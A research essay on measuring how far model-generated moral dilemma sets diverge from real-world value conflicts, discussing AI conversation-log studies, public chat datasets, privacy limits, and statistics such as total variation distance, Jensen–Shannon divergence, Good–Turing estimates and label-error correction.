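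In a pilot programme, outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations held in April and May 2026. They could test their questions on WildChat first, but Anthropic showed them only aggregated results from its own users. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the Stanford team rated 56% of conversations with a task to act on as consequential or high-stakes, and legal and financial guidance scored highest. That figure includes work tasks, so it can't be compared with the 6% who asked for personal guidance.

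### Why the shares differ between companies

OpenAI's figures for advice look much higher than Anthropic's. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used models to classify messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts. About 49% were "asking", meaning the user wanted information or advice. Classified by topic, about 29% were "practical guidance".

That is nearly five times Anthropic's 6%, but the two companies define guidance differently. OpenAI's category includes tutoring, which makes up about 10% of all messages, as well as how-to instructions and creative ideas. A request for help with long division would count as practical guidance for OpenAI but not in Anthropic's study, which counts people asking what to do in their personal lives.

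OpenAI's closest category to personal conflicts, "relationships and personal reflection", accounts for 1.9% of messages. For Claude, relationship guidance accounts for about 0.7% of the filtered conversations (12% of 5.9%). These figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's category also includes people reflecting on their lives without asking what to do, while Anthropic has separate domains for personal development and spirituality.

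The companies also counted different units: conversations or messages. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that nine people each send one message about cooking and a tenth sends eleven messages about a breakup. The breakup is 10% of the conversations but 55% of the messages. People in distress may well write more messages than people who want a recipe, and counting messages would then raise the share for relationships.

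Even studies from the same company can be hard to compare. In 2025, Anthropic studied "affective" conversations, in which people talk to Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. These include interpersonal advice, coaching, companionship and romantic roleplay. The guidance study excludes the last two unless the person asks what to do. Someone who calmly asks how to pay off a credit card would count in the guidance study but probably not in the earlier one.

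The studies may also miss people who never ask for advice directly. For example, a woman might ask for help wording a message to her sister after a quarrel over who should take in their mother. She faces a value conflict but hasn't asked what to do, so Anthropic's guidance classifier would probably miss her request. The study of affective conversations excluded requests to create content, which might have removed hers, and OpenAI would most likely have counted it as writing.

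## What conversation analyses cannot show

Even if every AI company counted requests for advice in the same way, a researcher couldn't turn the figures into a baseline of value conflicts. The studies record values and topics instead of conflicts, and almost nobody can look at the conversations behind them. Companies could fix some of this with little effort. The privacy rules that limit access are a harder problem, because without them people might reasonably object to the studies.

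### Two values in one conversation may not be in conflict

We can infer very little about how often two values appear together from how often each one appears. If one value appears in a share *a* of conversations and another in a share *b*, the share that contains both can be anything from max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) to the smaller of *a* and *b*. For example, if honesty and kindness each appear in 20% of conversations, both could appear in anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. If the two values were independent, both would appear in 4%.

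Even with an exact figure for this overlap, we wouldn't know how many conversations involve a conflict between values. A model that lists values would write "honesty, kindness" both for someone who wants help thanking a friend for being honest and kind and for the dinner guest who dislikes the food, though only the guest has to choose between the two.

Huang and colleagues published some pairs of values, but each pair joins one of the user's values to one of Claude's. Where the user had expressed a value, the most common pair was authenticity on both sides, in about 1.7% of conversations. When Claude strongly resisted, the most common pair was "creative freedom" for the user and "ethical boundaries" for Claude. Those values clash, but the clash is between a person and an assistant, and the person may not feel torn.

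A company could learn more about the conflicts users face by changing the question Clio uses to summarize conversations. The analyst sets this question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and could instead ask what the user would have to give up under each option. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for $48.81 at 2024 prices, so processing the 639,000 behind Anthropic's guidance study would cost about $310.

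Asking for both values in one answer would also help with a limit on the data. By default, Huang and colleagues could relate only two attributes at a time, because Clio gave them totals and not individual conversations. To study the user's values, Claude's values and the type of response together, they had to draw a new sample of 1.5 million conversations and separate it by response type first. A researcher who wants to know which two values conflict when people ask about an ageing parent has three attributes to relate, the topic and each of the values, but only two if the pair of values is recorded as one attribute.

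Models may be bad at noticing conflicts that people don't spell out. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, tested 16 models on the simpler problem of noticing when a user's new request clashes with an earlier one. For example, someone planning a trip with a wife and children later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The models had to label each new message as normal, an open change of mind or an unstated conflict. On average they recognized 25% of the unstated conflicts, and the best model recognized 53%. They often labelled the ones they missed as normal.

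A model would probably miss many of the value conflicts in a log, though it wouldn't necessarily find exactly a quarter of them, because the test was small and used conflicts between instructions rather than values. The models were right more often when their explanations included the actual reason for the clash, so asking a model to describe both sides before it decides whether there is a conflict may help.

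### What the privacy rules hide

Recording pairs of values would also leave few conversations for each pair. The table shows how the 37,657 guidance conversations in Anthropic's study would divide among pairs of values at each of the three levels of grouping used in the study of four Reddit advice forums.

| Groups of values | Possible pairs | Average conversations per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6,276 |
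| 33 | 528 | 71 |
| 175 | 15,225 | 2.5 |

Most of the pairs in the last row would probably fall below Clio's minimum cluster size and disappear.

Narrow conflicts have the same problem. If one in 50,000 people who ask for guidance (an invented rate) were deciding whether to tell an adult daughter that her biological father was a sperm donor, we would expect 0.75 such conversations among the 37,657, with a 47% chance of none. If there were one, Clio would still leave it out of the results.

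The minimum cluster size can also hide conflicts that are much more common than this. If the minimum were 50 conversations (another invented number), a conflict could appear in 49 conversations, or 0.13% of the total, without getting its own cluster. The 29 types that Yudkin and colleagues used for AITA would all meet the minimum, since even the rarest appears in 1.2% of posts. But those types are broad, and many specific conflicts within them would fall below it.

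A rare conflict can also be hidden inside a larger cluster. For example, the three people in a sample who ask about donor conception might end up among 500 who want advice on talking to grown-up children. The model that names the cluster reads a random 50 of its summaries, which would include at least one of the three only about 27% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues also instructed the model to pick a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.

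These losses matter because most of the gaps in a generated set are probably rare conflicts. A model that writes dilemmas tends to produce familiar situations, so it is more likely to leave out a family's donor secret than a quarrel over money. But an unusual conflict can also identify the person who has it. If only a few people in a town are in that situation, a relative might recognize one of them even from a description without names. Clio's privacy check accounts for this by treating information as private if it points to a group as small as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

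The generated set may also have lost its rare items, as DailyDilemmas did when Chiu and colleagues dropped its rarest values. If both collections lack rare cases, they will look more alike than they should.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns and can't prove that a pattern is absent. So the lack of a match among the published clusters is only weak evidence that a generated dilemma is unrealistic.

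A rare conflict is easier to look for if somebody has already thought of it. Clio can filter every conversation by a yes-or-no question, which is how Anthropic found conversations about the 2024 US elections. Ten million guidance conversations would include about 200 cases of a one-in-50,000 conflict, which might be enough to meet the minimum. A researcher could find a conflict in an old advice column and ask a company to check how often people still bring it up. This method wouldn't find conflicts that nobody thought to look for.

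A company could also publish the share of conversations that fell into deleted clusters. If it were 3%, the deleted conflicts could make up no more than 3% of all conversations, although that limit wouldn't cover conflicts hidden inside larger clusters. Outsiders can't currently estimate the loss well. Tamkin and colleagues don't even disclose the number of clusters, because it could help people coordinating misuse of Claude keep their activity too small to be noticed.

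### How the assistant changes the record

People bring an assistant the problems they expect it to help with. Someone who thinks Claude will refuse to discuss sex, or lecture them about it, may never ask. A conflict that is rare in the conversation log could therefore be common among the assistant's users.

The assistant's replies affect what people say next. Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Some criticized its first assessment, and others added a lot of one-sided detail. A husband who seems a bit thoughtless in the first message could seem cruel by the tenth, partly because his wife is arguing with the assistant.

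Researchers can avoid this by using only the first message. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did so when collecting real questions for a test of models' values. But a first message often leaves out the conflict. For example, a woman who wants help wording a message to her sister may not mention their mother's part in the conflict until later.

Counts of the assistant's values depend on which model answered. Huang and colleagues found "helpfulness" in 24.0% of subjective conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.5% of those with Claude 3 Opus. Differences in how people used the models explain only part of such gaps. Even within creative writing, "authenticity" appeared in 8.9% of conversations with Opus and 2.3% of those in the main sample, which was mostly Sonnet.

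The values recorded for Claude can also come from the task it was given, much as persuasive posts counted as strong support. If a user asks for a prayer, the labelling model may list "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values, and Huang and colleagues weren't sure that it should.

The labelling model's own tendencies may affect the results. Claude labelled the conversations in this study, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be predisposed to see helpfulness, which was the most common value. They also suggest that Claude may be better at recognizing the principles behind its own answers. To find out how much the choice of labeller matters, researchers could have several companies' models label the same public conversations.

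People's labels can be doubtful too. Han and colleagues took texts from two datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, in which crowd workers or models had labelled each text with a value. They asked people how close each text was to their own thoughts, and measured those people's values with a standard questionnaire. We might expect people who value tradition to find a text labelled "tradition" closer to their thinking. The labels passed this kind of test for only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts.

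The other labels may still have been right about what the texts were about. A text can be about tradition without appealing to traditional people, especially if it is a bad argument. A baseline of conflicts mainly requires identifying which values are at stake, so the result is less damaging for that purpose than it looks. But labels like these can't show that the people who wrote the texts held those values.

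### Private data from one company's users

Anthropic says that Claude's users don't represent the population. Researchers who study AITA can try to correct for who posts there, because Hou and colleagues found ages and genders in many posts. Outsiders can't search Claude's conversations for these details. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location, for privacy reasons, so its results can't show whether a conflict is more common in one country than in another.

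Of the people who asked Claude for guidance, 22% mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Any problem they took only to a friend is missing from the log.

Researchers outside the company also can't re-sort the conversations. Two teams sorted overlapping collections of AITA posts, which is how we know that the share about family depends on the coding scheme. Huang and colleagues released their list of values and the frequency of each, but not the conversations. If another researcher thinks that "healthy boundaries" combines two different ideas, they can't split the count.

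Outside researchers can still apply the company's scheme to a generated set, because Huang and colleagues printed their prompts in full. But a generated dilemma doesn't come with an assistant's reply. Researchers would have to get a model to answer every dilemma before extracting values, and the comparison would then partly reflect that model.

### The public logs

The two best-known public collections of conversations are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about a million each. According to Tamkin and colleagues, WildChat came from people who were given free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models.

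These origins probably explain some of what people asked. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found that a large share of WildChat was requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models could do and would agree to do, including a large cluster called "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Someone who types a moral dilemma into a site for comparing models may well be testing the model rather than facing the dilemma themselves.

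Neither collection is therefore a good guide to how often people ask an assistant about their own conflicts. Both are more useful for checking what a label means, because anyone can read the conversation behind it. Huang and colleagues print one WildChat conversation in which a user asks for proof that foreign exchange trading is forbidden in Islam, and the assistant explains that scholars disagree. Their model listed the user's values as "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence".

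The user behind this list could be a Muslim trader torn between faith and income, or someone who wants an article to publish. The second reading is possible because the user then repeats that the trading is forbidden and asks for something trustworthy that a human could have written. A researcher who can read the text can mark the case as doubtful or leave it out, but in a private log it would be counted under religious conviction.

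Open logs also have no minimum cluster size. If WildChat had the same share of guidance as Anthropic's filtered sample (5.9%), it would contain about 59,000 guidance conversations. That is probably an overestimate, because WildChat includes many image prompts. Still, a conflict found in one of every 50,000 guidance conversations might appear once, and one readable example is enough to show that somebody asked about it.

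ShareGPT, another public collection, contains ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share. It therefore favors conversations they found impressive or funny over those they would rather keep private, such as one in which a man confesses to reading his wife's messages.

### A test made from real questions

Han and colleagues built a test of models' values from real questions. They took questions from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and added AITA posts and Dear Abby letters because they wanted more situations involving values than people usually bring to a model. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful questions and keep those that could draw out different values, then checked the rest by hand, which left 104 questions.

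Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write five answers to each question, each from a different point of view. They had first asked it to aim each answer at a particular value, but only 11.25% of those answers expressed the intended value. Dilemmas generated by giving a model a value to write about, as Rakshit and colleagues did, may have the same problem, although Han and colleagues tested answers rather than dilemmas.

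An average of 46 people then rated how similar each of the 520 answers was to their own thoughts, and filled in a questionnaire about their values. An answer counted as a measure of a value if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' scores on that value. Basing the test on what people say they value is better than relying on a labeller's impression.

The researchers checked every answer against ten values, which makes 5,200 possible links. They report that 549 passed, counting both positive and negative links. With 46 people per answer, about 220 would be expected to pass by chance even if none were real. Finding out which of the 549 are real would require a second group of people.

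The researchers gave the test to 44 models, which rated the answers in the same way. Most of the models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and scored low on power, achievement and tradition. These scores are relative, because the researchers subtracted each model's average rating. But the test never makes a model choose between two values. A model can agree with both a caring answer and an ambitious one, so its ratings may not show which it would pick if it had to choose.

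The 104 questions aren't a baseline either. The test avoids invented questions, but the researchers chose these to bring out a range of values, so the mix of topics can't show how often people ask about each one.

Private logs are still the better source for frequencies, since they record what people ask in a product they use every day. But public logs are better for working out the categories, because several people could read the same few hundred WildChat conversations, argue about which ones contain a value conflict, and rewrite the instructions until they mostly agreed. A company could then apply those instructions to its private conversations and publish the totals. Any difference between those totals and the ones for WildChat wouldn't come from two teams defining a value conflict differently.

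## How to measure the gap between a generated set and a baseline

To compare a generated set with a baseline, a researcher first decides which conflicts the baseline should represent, because that determines where to get them. The researcher then sorts both collections with the same coding scheme, estimates each category's share of each collection, and compares the shares. Finally, the researcher works out how much of the difference could come from chance or labelling mistakes. Most errors come from the steps other than the comparison, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

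### One scheme for both sets

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) sorted questions by what the student was trying to do. They were testing a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and other university business in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook had written 1,851 questions from the university's documents, and students had supplied 322 that they said they had recently needed answered. Two people who knew the faculty well read the students' questions, noted the aim of each, and merged their notes into one list of categories. The list was fixed before any of the generated questions were labelled.

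Fixing the list of categories early stops coders from making the two sets look more or less alike by redrawing a category after they see the model's questions. Because the list started from the real questions, it also included needs that were missing from the model's questions. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of what students asked, but the model generated none. It also generated too few questions about class schedules (8.3%, against 27.0% for students) and too many about internships (9.7%, against 2.2%).

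If a coding scheme is built only from real dilemmas, coders will have to force any generated dilemma that resembles nothing in the baseline into a category that doesn't fit. They therefore need an "other" label, and somebody should read the dilemmas that receive it.

Ideally, coders also wouldn't know which set an item came from. Hiding the source would have been hard in the Warsaw study, where students wrote questions like "Timetable?" and the generated questions averaged 15.7 words. Forum posts and three-sentence dilemmas are just as easy to tell apart, so a researcher might have to summarize both in the same format before coding.

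### Why published tables can't be set side by side

The main problem with comparing published tables instead of doing the labelling is that studies differ in how many labels they give each item. Anthropic gave each guidance conversation a single topic, whereas readers recruited by Nguyen and colleagues ticked an average of 1.70 topics per AITA post. The most probable topic was also often only slightly ahead of the next one (the average difference in probability was 0.141), so the choice of a single topic can be nearly arbitrary.

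Suppose a collection has 100 conflicts, of which 30 are only about family, 30 only about money and 40 about both. Suppose a coder who has to choose one topic per conflict finds family more prominent in 30 of those 40.

| Way of counting | Family | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Every topic that applies | 70% | 70% |
| Only the most prominent topic | 60% | 40% |
| Half a point each when both apply | 50% | 50% |

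The share of money dilemmas differs by 30 percentage points between the first two rows, even though both describe the same collection. Any of the three methods is fine as long as the researcher uses it on both sets. The first method is good for comparing one category at a time, but its shares add up to more than 100%, so it doesn't work with the distance measure below.

### Coverage and distance

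Let *b*ᵢ be the share of the baseline in category *i*, and *g*ᵢ the share of the generated set in that category. Three numbers are useful:

- The *share of baseline mass covered* is the sum of *b*ᵢ over all categories that contain at least one generated dilemma. ("Mass" just means the total share.) It falls when the generated set has missing categories.
- The *share of generated items with a real counterpart* is the sum of *g*ᵢ over all categories that occur in the baseline. It falls when the model writes about conflicts that the baseline doesn't contain.
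- The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |*b*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common.

In the Warsaw study, the generated questions missed only one of 18 categories, the academic calendar, and so covered 92.5% of the baseline. Every generated question fitted a category made for students' questions, so each had a real counterpart, but only in that weak sense.

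Coverage is a lenient measure, because one dilemma in 10,000 is enough to cover a category. A researcher can be stricter and require, say, ten dilemmas per category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a threshold like this to find situations for which a machine learning system has too few examples to be reliable.

The table shows how the distance works by comparing an invented generated set with the shares from Anthropic's guidance study, with the five smaller domains and the leftovers combined as "other". The last two columns compare the same set with an invented forum where people mostly write about relationships. Gaps are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the generated set has the larger share.

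| Category | Generated set | Claude guidance | Gap | Invented forum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8% | 27% | −19 | 3% | +5 |
| Career | 25% | 26% | −1 | 10% | +15 |
| Relationships | 40% | 12% | +28 | 60% | −20 |
| Finance | 5% | 11% | −6 | 5% | 0 |
| Other | 22% | 24% | −2 | 22% | 0 |

The absolute gaps between the generated set and the guidance conversations are 19, 1, 28, 6 and 2 points. They add up to 56 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.28. To match the baseline, 28% of the generated dilemmas would have to be replaced with ones from other categories. The replaced dilemmas would all be about relationships, the only category the set has too many of.

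The distance between the set and the forum is 0.20, and the set has too few relationship dilemmas compared with the forum. A developer would delete many of these dilemmas to match the first baseline but add more to match the forum.

The choice of baseline can also reverse a ranking of two generated sets. A second invented set, with 25% health, 30% career, 15% relationships, 10% finance and 20% other, is 0.07 from the guidance conversations and 0.47 from the forum. It is much closer than the first set to the guidance conversations but much farther from the forum. Which comparison matters depends on the target population, which has to be chosen first because it can't be inferred from the distances.

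Both sets cover 100% of both baselines, because it is hard to miss any of five broad categories. Broad categories also hide differences in frequency. If we merged health and relationships into "personal life", that category would contain 48% of the first set and 39% of the guidance conversations, and the distance would drop from 0.28 to 0.09. Merging categories can never increase the distance, so a small distance is weak evidence of similarity unless the categories are fairly detailed.

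### Empty categories and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Machine learning researchers often compare distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

*D*(*b* ‖ *g*) = Σ *b*ᵢ log₂(*b*ᵢ / *g*ᵢ)

If a category occurs in the baseline but not in the generated set, *g*ᵢ is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the divergence is infinite. A set that lacks one obscure category then gets the same score as a set that lacks most of them. This is a serious drawback because researchers want to find missing categories.

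Swapping *b* and *g* avoids the infinity in this case, but only because a category with no generated dilemmas then contributes nothing. The swapped version becomes infinite when the generated set includes a category that the baseline lacks.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports both directions for user simulators, which are language models that play the part of a person talking to an assistant. The first direction is high when simulators fail to do things that real users do, and the second is high when simulators do things that real users rarely do. The researchers smoothed the counts, adding a small amount to every category, to avoid dividing by zero.

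Smoothing makes the divergence depend on an arbitrary choice of how much to add to each category's count. If a set of 1,000 dilemmas has none about finance, while 11% of the baseline is about finance, adding 1 to the count in each of the five categories makes finance contribute about 0.75 bits to the divergence. Adding 0.01 instead makes it contribute about 1.48 bits.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* solves this by comparing each set with the average of the two, which is above zero for every category that appears in either set. It runs from 0 to 1 bit. Kucia and Gawlik found 0.203 bits between the students' questions and the generated ones. The first comparison in the table above gives about 0.105, but this doesn't show a closer match, because that comparison uses five categories and the Warsaw scheme had 18. Total variation distance also copes with empty categories and is easier to explain,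 so it is probably the better default. It doesn't distinguish excess from shortage, however, so a researcher should report the two coverage shares next to it. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argues more generally that a single score can't distinguish between different ways of failing.

### How much of the gap is chance

Two random samples from the same population rarely match exactly, and every mismatch adds to the distance. The shares in a random sample of 100 conversations from the guidance baseline would be about 0.08 away from the baseline's on average. For 1,000 conversations, the average is about 0.025, so a distance of 0.28 isn't chance. But with 175 equally common categories, even a sample of 1,000 would be about 0.17 away on average, so a researcher who picks a detailed scheme needs a much larger sample.

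Kucia and Gawlik measured this directly. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions and compared each with the full generated set. The divergence averaged 0.016 bits, far below the 0.203 between generated and real questions, so the size of the generated set doesn't explain the gap. (It tells us less about luck on the other side. All the real questions came from 89 students, and another 89 might have asked different ones.)

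A comparison between two real samples covers more sources of error. Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal, and ran the whole analysis on the two groups. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups was 0.028 for coding conversations; for the closest simulator, it was 0.246. Someone with a baseline of dilemmas could split it at random and attribute to chance any gap smaller than the distance between the halves. If two consecutive years of AITA posts differed by more than that distance, the comparison would show how much the baseline changes over time.

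Uncertainty estimates need to account for items that come in groups. Rakshit and colleagues' set has about four versions of each scenario, which are much less informative than four unrelated dilemmas. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample many times and recalculating the result, should therefore redraw whole scenarios rather than single messages.

### Conflicts that nobody has seen yet

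The baseline is a sample as well, and it will lack some kinds of conflict that exist in the target population. Suppose that a researcher gives each of 1,000 posts a single label and adds a new category whenever a post doesn't fit an existing one. At the end, 40 categories contain exactly one post. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the unseen mass, meaning the chance that the next post would need a new category, is

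*f*₁ / *n* = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

where *f*₁ is the number of categories seen once and *n* is the number of posts.

The reasoning is to remove each post in turn and check whether the other 999 include its category. For exactly 40 posts, they don't, so 4% of the posts would have introduced a new category if they had arrived last. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a straightforward argument for it, but Good later forgot it.

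Given this estimate, a generated set that covers 92% of the posts in this sample covers between about 88% and 92% of the population, depending on how many of the unseen conflicts it includes.

Those figures are rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any population if the draws are independent. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 posts, and within 1.6 points for 100,000. The bound allows for the worst case, and the actual error will usually be much smaller.

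The result also depends on how finely the coder divides conflicts. If one post is coded as "refused to lend brother money" and another as "wouldn't give brother a loan", one category seen twice is counted as two categories seen once each. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that such paraphrases inflate the estimate. A fixed list of broad categories can make the estimate too low. Each of the 29 types that Yudkin and colleagues used appears in thousands of AITA posts, so *f*₁ is zero, but this doesn't show that AITA contains every kind of conflict.

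Each post also needs a single label. If posts have several, *f*₁ / *n* estimates the average number of new categories the next post will add, not the unseen mass.

When applied to the generated set, the method instead estimates what the same generator has yet to produce, as *NOVA* (2026) explains. A model that wrote only about honesty would soon stop producing new categories, and its unseen mass would be close to zero. This can happen early. Just 165 of the Warsaw questions included 93% of the categories found in all 1,851, yet the academic calendar never appeared.

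### Correcting for labelling errors

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. When a program does the labelling, researchers can reuse the correction given earlier for detectors of AI-written posts, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *p* is the true share, *q* is the share the program measures, *t* is its true-positive rate and *f* is its false-positive rate. If a program labels 10% of posts as containing broken promises, detects 80% of the real ones and mislabels 5% of other posts, then *p* = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.067, so the measured share is about 1.5 times the true share.

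Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that uncorrected labels overstate small shares and understate large ones. With the error rates above, the dividing line is a true share of 20%. Most categories in a detailed scheme fall below 20%, so they will tend to look too common. Errors also make a generated set look more like its baseline. If the error rates are the same for both sets, every gap is multiplied by *t* − *f*, so a real gap of 10 points is measured as 7.5.

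Correcting the figure makes it more uncertain, because *t* and *f* are themselves estimates from hand-labelled posts. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting interval. In a simple version, with 1,000 posts labelled by the program and hand labels for 100 posts that have a broken promise and 100 that don't, the interval around the 6.7% runs from about 1% to 13%. Four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, so for a rare category it makes sense to hand-label mostly posts that don't belong to it. With 1,000 of those instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 4% to 10%.

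The hand-labelled posts should also be a random sample of the material. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that error rates measured on conveniently chosen examples can lead to the wrong correction.

A weak labeller can make the correction almost useless. If *t* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.20, an increase in the reported share from 22% to 25% raises the corrected share from 20% to 50%.

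Using error rates measured only on forum posts to correct the figure for generated dilemmas can reverse the result. Suppose the true share of broken promises is 6.7% in the baseline and 8% in the generated set. Suppose also that the program does better on the generated dilemmas because they are short and tidy, catching 95% of broken promises and mislabeling 1% of the other dilemmas. It would label 8.5% of the generated set as broken promises. Correcting that figure with the forum's error rates gives 4.7%, so the researcher would conclude that the generated set has fewer broken promises than the baseline, when it has more.

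Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two real models answered biology questions and found that correcting the results with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Each set therefore needs its own hand-labelled sample, even though this doubles the work.

### What models miss when they label values

Models make lopsided errors when they label values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked which value each text expressed. Across the 20 models with usable output, the right value was the first answer 68.3% of the time and among the top three 89.2% of the time.

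The models were least accurate on universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. They correctly labelled 47.5% of the texts that expressed it and mislabelled 29.5% as benevolence, which is concern for the people close to you. They made the opposite mistake in only 2.9% of benevolence texts. As a result, universalism received 5.8% of the labels when it should have received 10%. Tradition received 6.7%, often because the models mislabelled it as conformity.

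About 83% of the universalism labels were right, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. Applied to these figures, the correction gives *p* = (0.058 − 0.011) / (0.475 − 0.011), or about 10%. This result is necessarily correct because the error rates come from the same texts.

Carrying the rates over to another collection would be riskier, because the false-positive rate for benevolence depends on how much universalism there is to mistake for it. In a set with 10% universalism, those mistakes would add about 3 points to benevolence, but with 30% they would add almost 9. A better method uses the full table of which values get mistaken for which, and solves for all ten shares together. The table has to be for the model that did the labelling, because error rates differ between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the most accurate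 model rarely did so.

Dilemmas may be harder to label than these texts. The researchers picked texts on which two other models agreed, so the texts are clearer than average. Each text also had a single correct label, whereas a dilemma has at least two values at stake. People found the task hard too, and two annotators working separately chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. The correction treats human labels as the truth, but when annotators disagree this often, there may be no single true share to recover.

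Models also seem to draw on a narrow range of values when they explain moral judgments. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a set of 1,618 dilemmas from AITA with 51,776 human judgments. The researchers had ten models judge the same dilemmas as many times as people had and give reasons. Another model then extracted the values from both the human and model reasons, and the researchers grouped these values into 60 categories.

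The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while the humans' ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the humans'. Nine values are on both top-ten lists, and together they made up 78.4% of mentions for models and 33.1% for humans. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.45, regardless of how the remaining mentions are divided among the other 51 values.

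That gap is large, but it concerns the reasons people and models give about dilemmas they didn't write. A model asked to write dilemmas might not be equally narrow, though the gap is a reason to check. Some of the gap may also come from labelling errors, which flatten a distribution. If the labelling model made more errors on Reddit comments than on other models' neat explanations, human values would look more varied than they are.

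Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 22,451 posts to remove signs of where they came from, then asked it three times whether each one came from AITA. They kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from AITA. These are presumably the least typical posts on the forum, so the dataset isn't a baseline for AITA conflicts.

### Matching texts instead of counting categories

Researchers can also compare the texts directly, without a coding scheme. A model converts every dilemma into an embedding, as Clio does with its summaries of conversations. Each real dilemma is given a neighbourhood that extends, for example, to its fifth-nearest real dilemma. *SOL* (2026) uses a version of this method for general web text. It defines *precision* as the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one real text's neighbourhood, and *coverage* as the share of real texts whose neighbourhood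 contains at least one generated text. These correspond to the two coverage shares defined above. Chiu and colleagues also matched texts when they checked DailyDilemmas against AITA.

Comparing embeddings can find gaps that no coder thought to look for. Its main weakness is that dilemmas with similar wording can involve different conflicts. An embedding might well put a student who wants to invent research experience next to one deciding whether to report a classmate for doing so, even though the first is tempted to lie and the second is torn between fairness and loyalty.

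Mehri and colleagues ran into this problem with their simulators. When they embedded the raw conversations, every simulator looked close to real users because the conversations shared words and subjects. The large differences appeared only after they had a model describe how each user behaved and embedded those descriptions instead. For dilemmas, one could similarly describe what the person stands to lose under each option and match the descriptions. But a model would probably write them, and it might overlook the same values that models miss when they label.

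A person therefore has to read a sample of the matches. Asking a model to confirm them is of limited help because true matches are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Compared with human labels for 164 pairs, it correctly accepted 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3.2% of the others. If 1% of the candidate pairs in a dilemma study described the same conflict, a model with those error rates would accept about 4% of all pairs, and nearly four in five of its matches would be wrong. The correction could recover the right number of matches but couldn't identify them.

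## Generated dilemma sets compared with, or built from, real conflicts

The clearest published comparison between generated and real dilemmas is Chiu and colleagues' 2024 check of DailyDilemmas against Reddit posts. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, which wrote the dilemmas, so the results are now mainly useful for showing how much such a check can establish. Several later projects instead had a model rewrite real conflicts.

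### How GPT-4 wrote DailyDilemmas

Chiu and colleagues built the set in five steps:

1. They drew short descriptions of actions from Social Chemistry 101, such as eating a food you don't like.
2. GPT-4 turned each action into a three-sentence dilemma with two options.
3. GPT-4 imagined a bad outcome for each option, in about 80 words.
4. GPT-4 listed everyone whom these outcomes might affect, directly or indirectly.
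5. GPT-4 named the values that mattered to each of these people and gave a reason for each value.

The choice of seeds in the first step affects which conflicts can appear. Social Chemistry 101 includes estimates of how many people would agree with each rule of thumb. To avoid clear-cut cases, Chiu and colleagues used actions with estimates of about 50% or 75–90%. But a conflict can be hard even when everybody agrees on the right thing to do. Nearly everyone would say that a man should visit his sick mother, even though he may have to give up his only free day to do it. Such an action would probably not have become a seed.

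GPT-4 also ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick the likeliest next word, because at higher temperatures it sometimes broke the required format. But each seed then produces only GPT-4's most typical dilemma, so nearly all the variety in the set has to come from the seeds.

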